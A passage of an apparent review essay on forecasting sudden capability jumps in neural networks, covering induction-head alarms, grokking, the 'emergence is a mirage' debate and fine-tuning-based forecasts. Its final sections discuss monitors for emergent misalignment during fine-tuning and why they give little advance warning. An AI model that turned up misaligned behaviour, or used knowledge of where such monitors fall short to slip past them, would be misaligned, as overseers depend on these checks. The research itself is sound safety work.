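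Predicting that the jump would come a fixed number of steps after the alarm also failed. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, made the gap between alarm and jump 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A gap of 975 steps would become more than 2,200, far outside the forecast. The earlier tests had succeeded because their changes happened not to alter the pace of training. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the gap depends on the rest of the circuit.

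Howe looked back over 80 runs and noticed that the alarm tended to come about 84% of the way to the jump. The new rule put the jump at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and it held in all five runs at a learning rate not used before. The equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted has no term for learning rate, so the internal signal supplied information that the training plan did not. But the new rule is much less precise than the old one. An alarm at step 5,000 gives a forecast of 5,550 to 6,800, an interval of 1,250 steps compared with 300 under the old rule. Howe has no tested explanation for the 84%.

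Forecasting was less successful on the 466 grokking runs in the same manuscript. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on similar held-out runs. It failed when Howe changed training so that parameter size no longer tracked the timing of generalisation. These changes disrupted the measurements that had kept false alarms down. Adding a condition based on the known role of parameter size restored a lead of 12,400 steps, but thresholds fitted on modular arithmetic did not work on image recognition, or vice versa.

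In one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%, because networks that would never generalise showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump. Another signal, which needed no labelled data, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs and turned out to be mostly detecting Howe's changes to training. This is a reason to be cautious about other general-purpose signals that researchers have tested only on transitions they already knew about.

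### How far the result reaches

The order of events holds in models that Howe did not train. In Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, the previous-token head was well established at 1.07 billion training tokens, while copying was still almost absent. Copying had jumped by the next public checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. Two generations of OLMo, another open family, showed the same order. Every Pythia model jumped at the same token count, which is consistent with the equation based on batch and context size. But neither family's checkpoints can test the forecasts, because they are too far apart and there is only one run for each combination of settings.

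Howe limits the claim to named capabilities with a known precursor in small models. The experiments cover only induction, which is an unusually favourable case because researchers had already worked out its circuit. A company training its largest model also has only one run, so it cannot use repeated runs to calibrate an alarm or check for false alarms on versions blocked from learning the capability. Howe suggests that companies could make blocked versions at any scale by removing the training data a capability needs, but they would have to pay for extra training runs.

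A monitor for emergent misalignment, a behaviour that does matter to safety, gave almost no warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used internal measurements to estimate how often a model would show the behaviour. The alarm and the danger point were both set at a rate of 6%. In the 24 runs that reached both, the alarm came before the danger point in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four, so the median lead was zero. Only 2% of the checks on harmless checkpoints gave a false positive. The monitor was good at detecting the change but could not forecast it, possibly because it estimated current misbehaviour rather than looking for an earlier part of the mechanism.

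In their survey, Barez and colleagues concluded that nearly all the evidence for internal early warning is retrospective, including the evidence for the local learning coefficient. They found other cases where the internal change comes first. In one type of language model, attention to grammatical structure forms before performance on grammar tests improves, and suppressing it delays the improvement. Circuits for recalling facts also form while factual performance is still flat. Both cases are candidates for the kind of test Howe ran on induction. Barez and colleagues do not mention Howe's work in their discussion of forecasting, and they call prospective forecasting of safety-relevant capabilities underdeveloped.

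Barez and colleagues also say that to act on a warning, a developer would need to monitor a chosen quantity during training, set its acceptable range in advance, intervene when it leaves that range, and then check that the unwanted capability does not return. They found no published system that does all of this at scale. Howe's work covers the monitoring step, but for a capability that developers have no reason to prevent.

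## Sudden jumps in larger models: the dispute and the internal evidence

Grokking and the formation of induction heads happen within one training run, but most of the public argument about sudden capabilities concerns finished models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

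One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion, so the ability did not appear at one fixed size. Another example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, which led its developers to suggest that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the changes they had proposed.

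### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the score is p^L. For a ten-token answer:

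| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 percentage points to the score, while the smaller step from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49. A short test exaggerates the effect, because the weakest model in the table would most likely get every question wrong on a 100-question test and so appear to lack the ability.

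Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by the number of token corrections it needed, instead of requiring a perfect answer, scores on the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the original metric. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

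They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities in a hand-compiled list. That share would be weaker evidence if BIG-Bench scored most tasks with those two metrics anyway. In a better test, they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump, and the jumps disappeared.

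Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. The average error of networks that compress and reconstruct images fell smoothly with size, but the same results showed a jump when they counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they had to get three characters right in a row.

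These tests show that a metric can create a jump by itself and that it probably did so in several famous cases. They do not show that every jump is an artefact, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming this. Schaeffer was less guarded in telling Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable jumps. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

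Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric, and found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved in small models while the scores stayed flat. But they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would rise. A forecaster needs both a smooth quantity to extrapolate and a rule for converting it into the score that matters. The table has such a rule because the answer has a fixed length and only one correct form, whereas a working program can vary in length and be written in many ways.

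A predictable jump can still be dangerous. If a cyberattack needs ten steps to go right, a model whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 95% goes from completing the attack about one time in ten to about six times in ten. That change matters to anyone relying on the attack to fail, even if the model improved smoothly at each step. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure policymakers care about may itself be discontinuous.

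### Transitions that remain under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. They compared each score with the model's pretraining loss, its loss on the general text it learns from. On eight benchmarks, the scores improved from the start. The other four contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

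Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, with continuous metrics. The probability that the models assigned to the correct answer began to rise at a similar threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for assigning 25% to each of the four options. A model can make that early improvement by spreading probability more evenly across the options, without getting better at identifying the correct answer. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly even when there is a threshold, which weakens the LaMDA test somewhat.

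The result is a threshold followed by a gradual climb, which is less abrupt than "jump" suggests. It also supports Nanda's untested suggestion that size and training are partly interchangeable, because models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss. Since scaling laws predict loss well, someone who knew the threshold could estimate which future model would cross it. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models past it. Their 28 smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, scored close to chance on all four benchmarks. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so it does not apply to other model families.

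Some transitions are visible only when researchers break the loss into smaller parts. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a 9-million-parameter network to add three-digit numbers. They followed the loss on each output token and grouped tokens with similar curves. The groups largely separated the digits of the answer but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. No group had its sharpest change after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off.

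They then divided each token's loss by the direction in which training moved the parameters. For a small step, the change in loss is roughly the sum of these products over a set of perpendicular directions:

(slope of the loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction)

Kangaslahti and colleagues added a correction for curvature and regrouped the tokens separately for each direction. In one group, 97% of the tokens now involved a carry. Of all the groups, 35.5% had their sharpest change after step 1,000. The researchers also applied the method to a language model with 40 million parameters and found sudden changes for particular grammatical constructions, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

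This supports the quantisation model's idea that a smooth curve can hide many small phase changes. However, the count of late changes is based only on where each curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, and the test does not require the change there to be steep. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose their directions using checkpoints from the whole run, so their method finds transitions only in retrospect.

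### Random timing

Comparing single runs across model sizes can also produce a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into successes and failures. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Anyone training only one model at each size would probably have seen a jump.

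The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error based on the loss. They also found it in Qwen2.5, an open language model, after resetting part of the half-billion-parameter version 80 times and retraining it on text that was 10% MMLU questions. Some runs scored near zero because they never learned the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored at about the level of guessing or better. The sudden change was largely in the ability to answer in the right format, so it is weak evidence of a jump in knowledge.

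Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. They tested four tasks, each with a single prompt: finishing the second copy of a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and picking the right name in a sentence about two people. They counted an ability as present once the model ranked the correct token first.

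Models of the same size gained the same ability at very different times. On the string task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models succeeded earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. Since this probability is a continuous metric, the scoring rule alone cannot explain the jump.

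To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. An attention head gives a weight to each earlier token, and these weights form its attention pattern. The researchers made each head in the earlier checkpoint use its pattern from the later one, without changing the earlier model's parameters. They then selected the 16 heads for which this most increased the probability of the correct token and replaced the patterns of all 16 together. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. On the string task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy, much as in an induction circuit.

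The experiment shows that the earlier model could already use the right information once something directed its attention there. It doesn't provide a warning, because the patterns came from a model that already had the ability. It also doesn't show whether the patterns formed before the ability did, since most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. When Baherwani and colleagues tried other strings on the largest models, the ability appeared at different times and the choice of heads changed. The sets of 16 heads for two strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads.

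Baherwani and colleagues used two artificial tasks to investigate why some patterns take so long to learn. In one, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. A small transformer learned the output bits in sudden jumps, in an order that varied with the random seed. In the other, each new cell in a row depended only on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length.

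Because the timing is random, developers cannot predict exactly when a jump will happen in a particular run from the model's size and training plan alone. They could still estimate a probability from repeated runs of small models, but this takes many runs. If ten out of ten succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The amount of randomness also depends on the ability. For instance, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed at similar times whatever the seed.

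An internal alarm like Howe's could in principle distinguish such runs, but Baherwani and colleagues did not attempt a forecast, and their results show little sign that an alarm would give advance warning. In the task with 16 input bits, the attention of two heads narrowed during the same short period that the loss on one output fell.

### Forecasts that use no internals

Snell and colleagues asked whether models that perform no better than chance on a task can reveal when larger ones will do better. They fine-tuned such models, which means that they trained them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so at an earlier stage, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved this point earlier still. They described the relationship with this equation:

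E = k · (log D)^α + C

E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. To predict what happens without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted the equation using checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability appeared. They then left out later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the ability appeared at 4.3 times the compute of the best model the forecast needed. The ratio was 3.9 for mathematical word problems, but only 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

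These were retrospective tests on existing models. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for difficult programming problems, which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could hardly solve. They predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger model in the series to test this on. They also do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a phase change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. Interpretability research could help answer this.

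In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for a smoother quantity to extrapolate. They give a model an expert's solution and measure its predictions at each token, such as how highly it ranks the token the expert used. A model may rank the expert's next step highly long before it can solve the whole problem alone. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, for 80 possible proxies. Their forecasts of benchmark accuracy, made from early checkpoints and extended to 18 times the compute, had about half the error of existing methods. This follows Schaeffer and colleagues' advice to forecast with continuous metrics.

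For a known task, these methods give earlier warning than the internal alarms tested so far. With Howe's original alarm for induction, the jump typically came when training had used only about 1.2 times as much compute as it had at the alarm, though the comparison is rough because those runs were all of one size. Neither Snell's method nor Patel's requires anyone to understand a circuit, but both require someone to name the ability beforehand and supply examples or expert solutions, so they would miss an ability that nobody had thought of.

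### Jumps in alignment during fine-tuning

Nanda's proposal also covers jumps in alignment, and emergent misalignment is the closest case that researchers have studied. There is little evidence that an internal change reliably comes before the bad behaviour. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tracks internal drift at each checkpoint, which can reveal misalignment before fine-tuning ends, but not necessarily before the model starts to misbehave. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which contrasts its results with earlier work by Turner and colleagues, tracked gradient size and the direction of parameter changes during fine-tuning. Neither shifted consistently, and the shifts that did occur did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. The paper also suggests that some of the apparent misalignment may come from artefacts of the training data and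 the tests. Ordinary behavioural tests may be enough to limit the damage in this case. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes training models to write insecure code over 40 steps, with frequent checkpoints. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. A developer who detects the misalignment late can therefore return to that checkpoint and lose little of the training.
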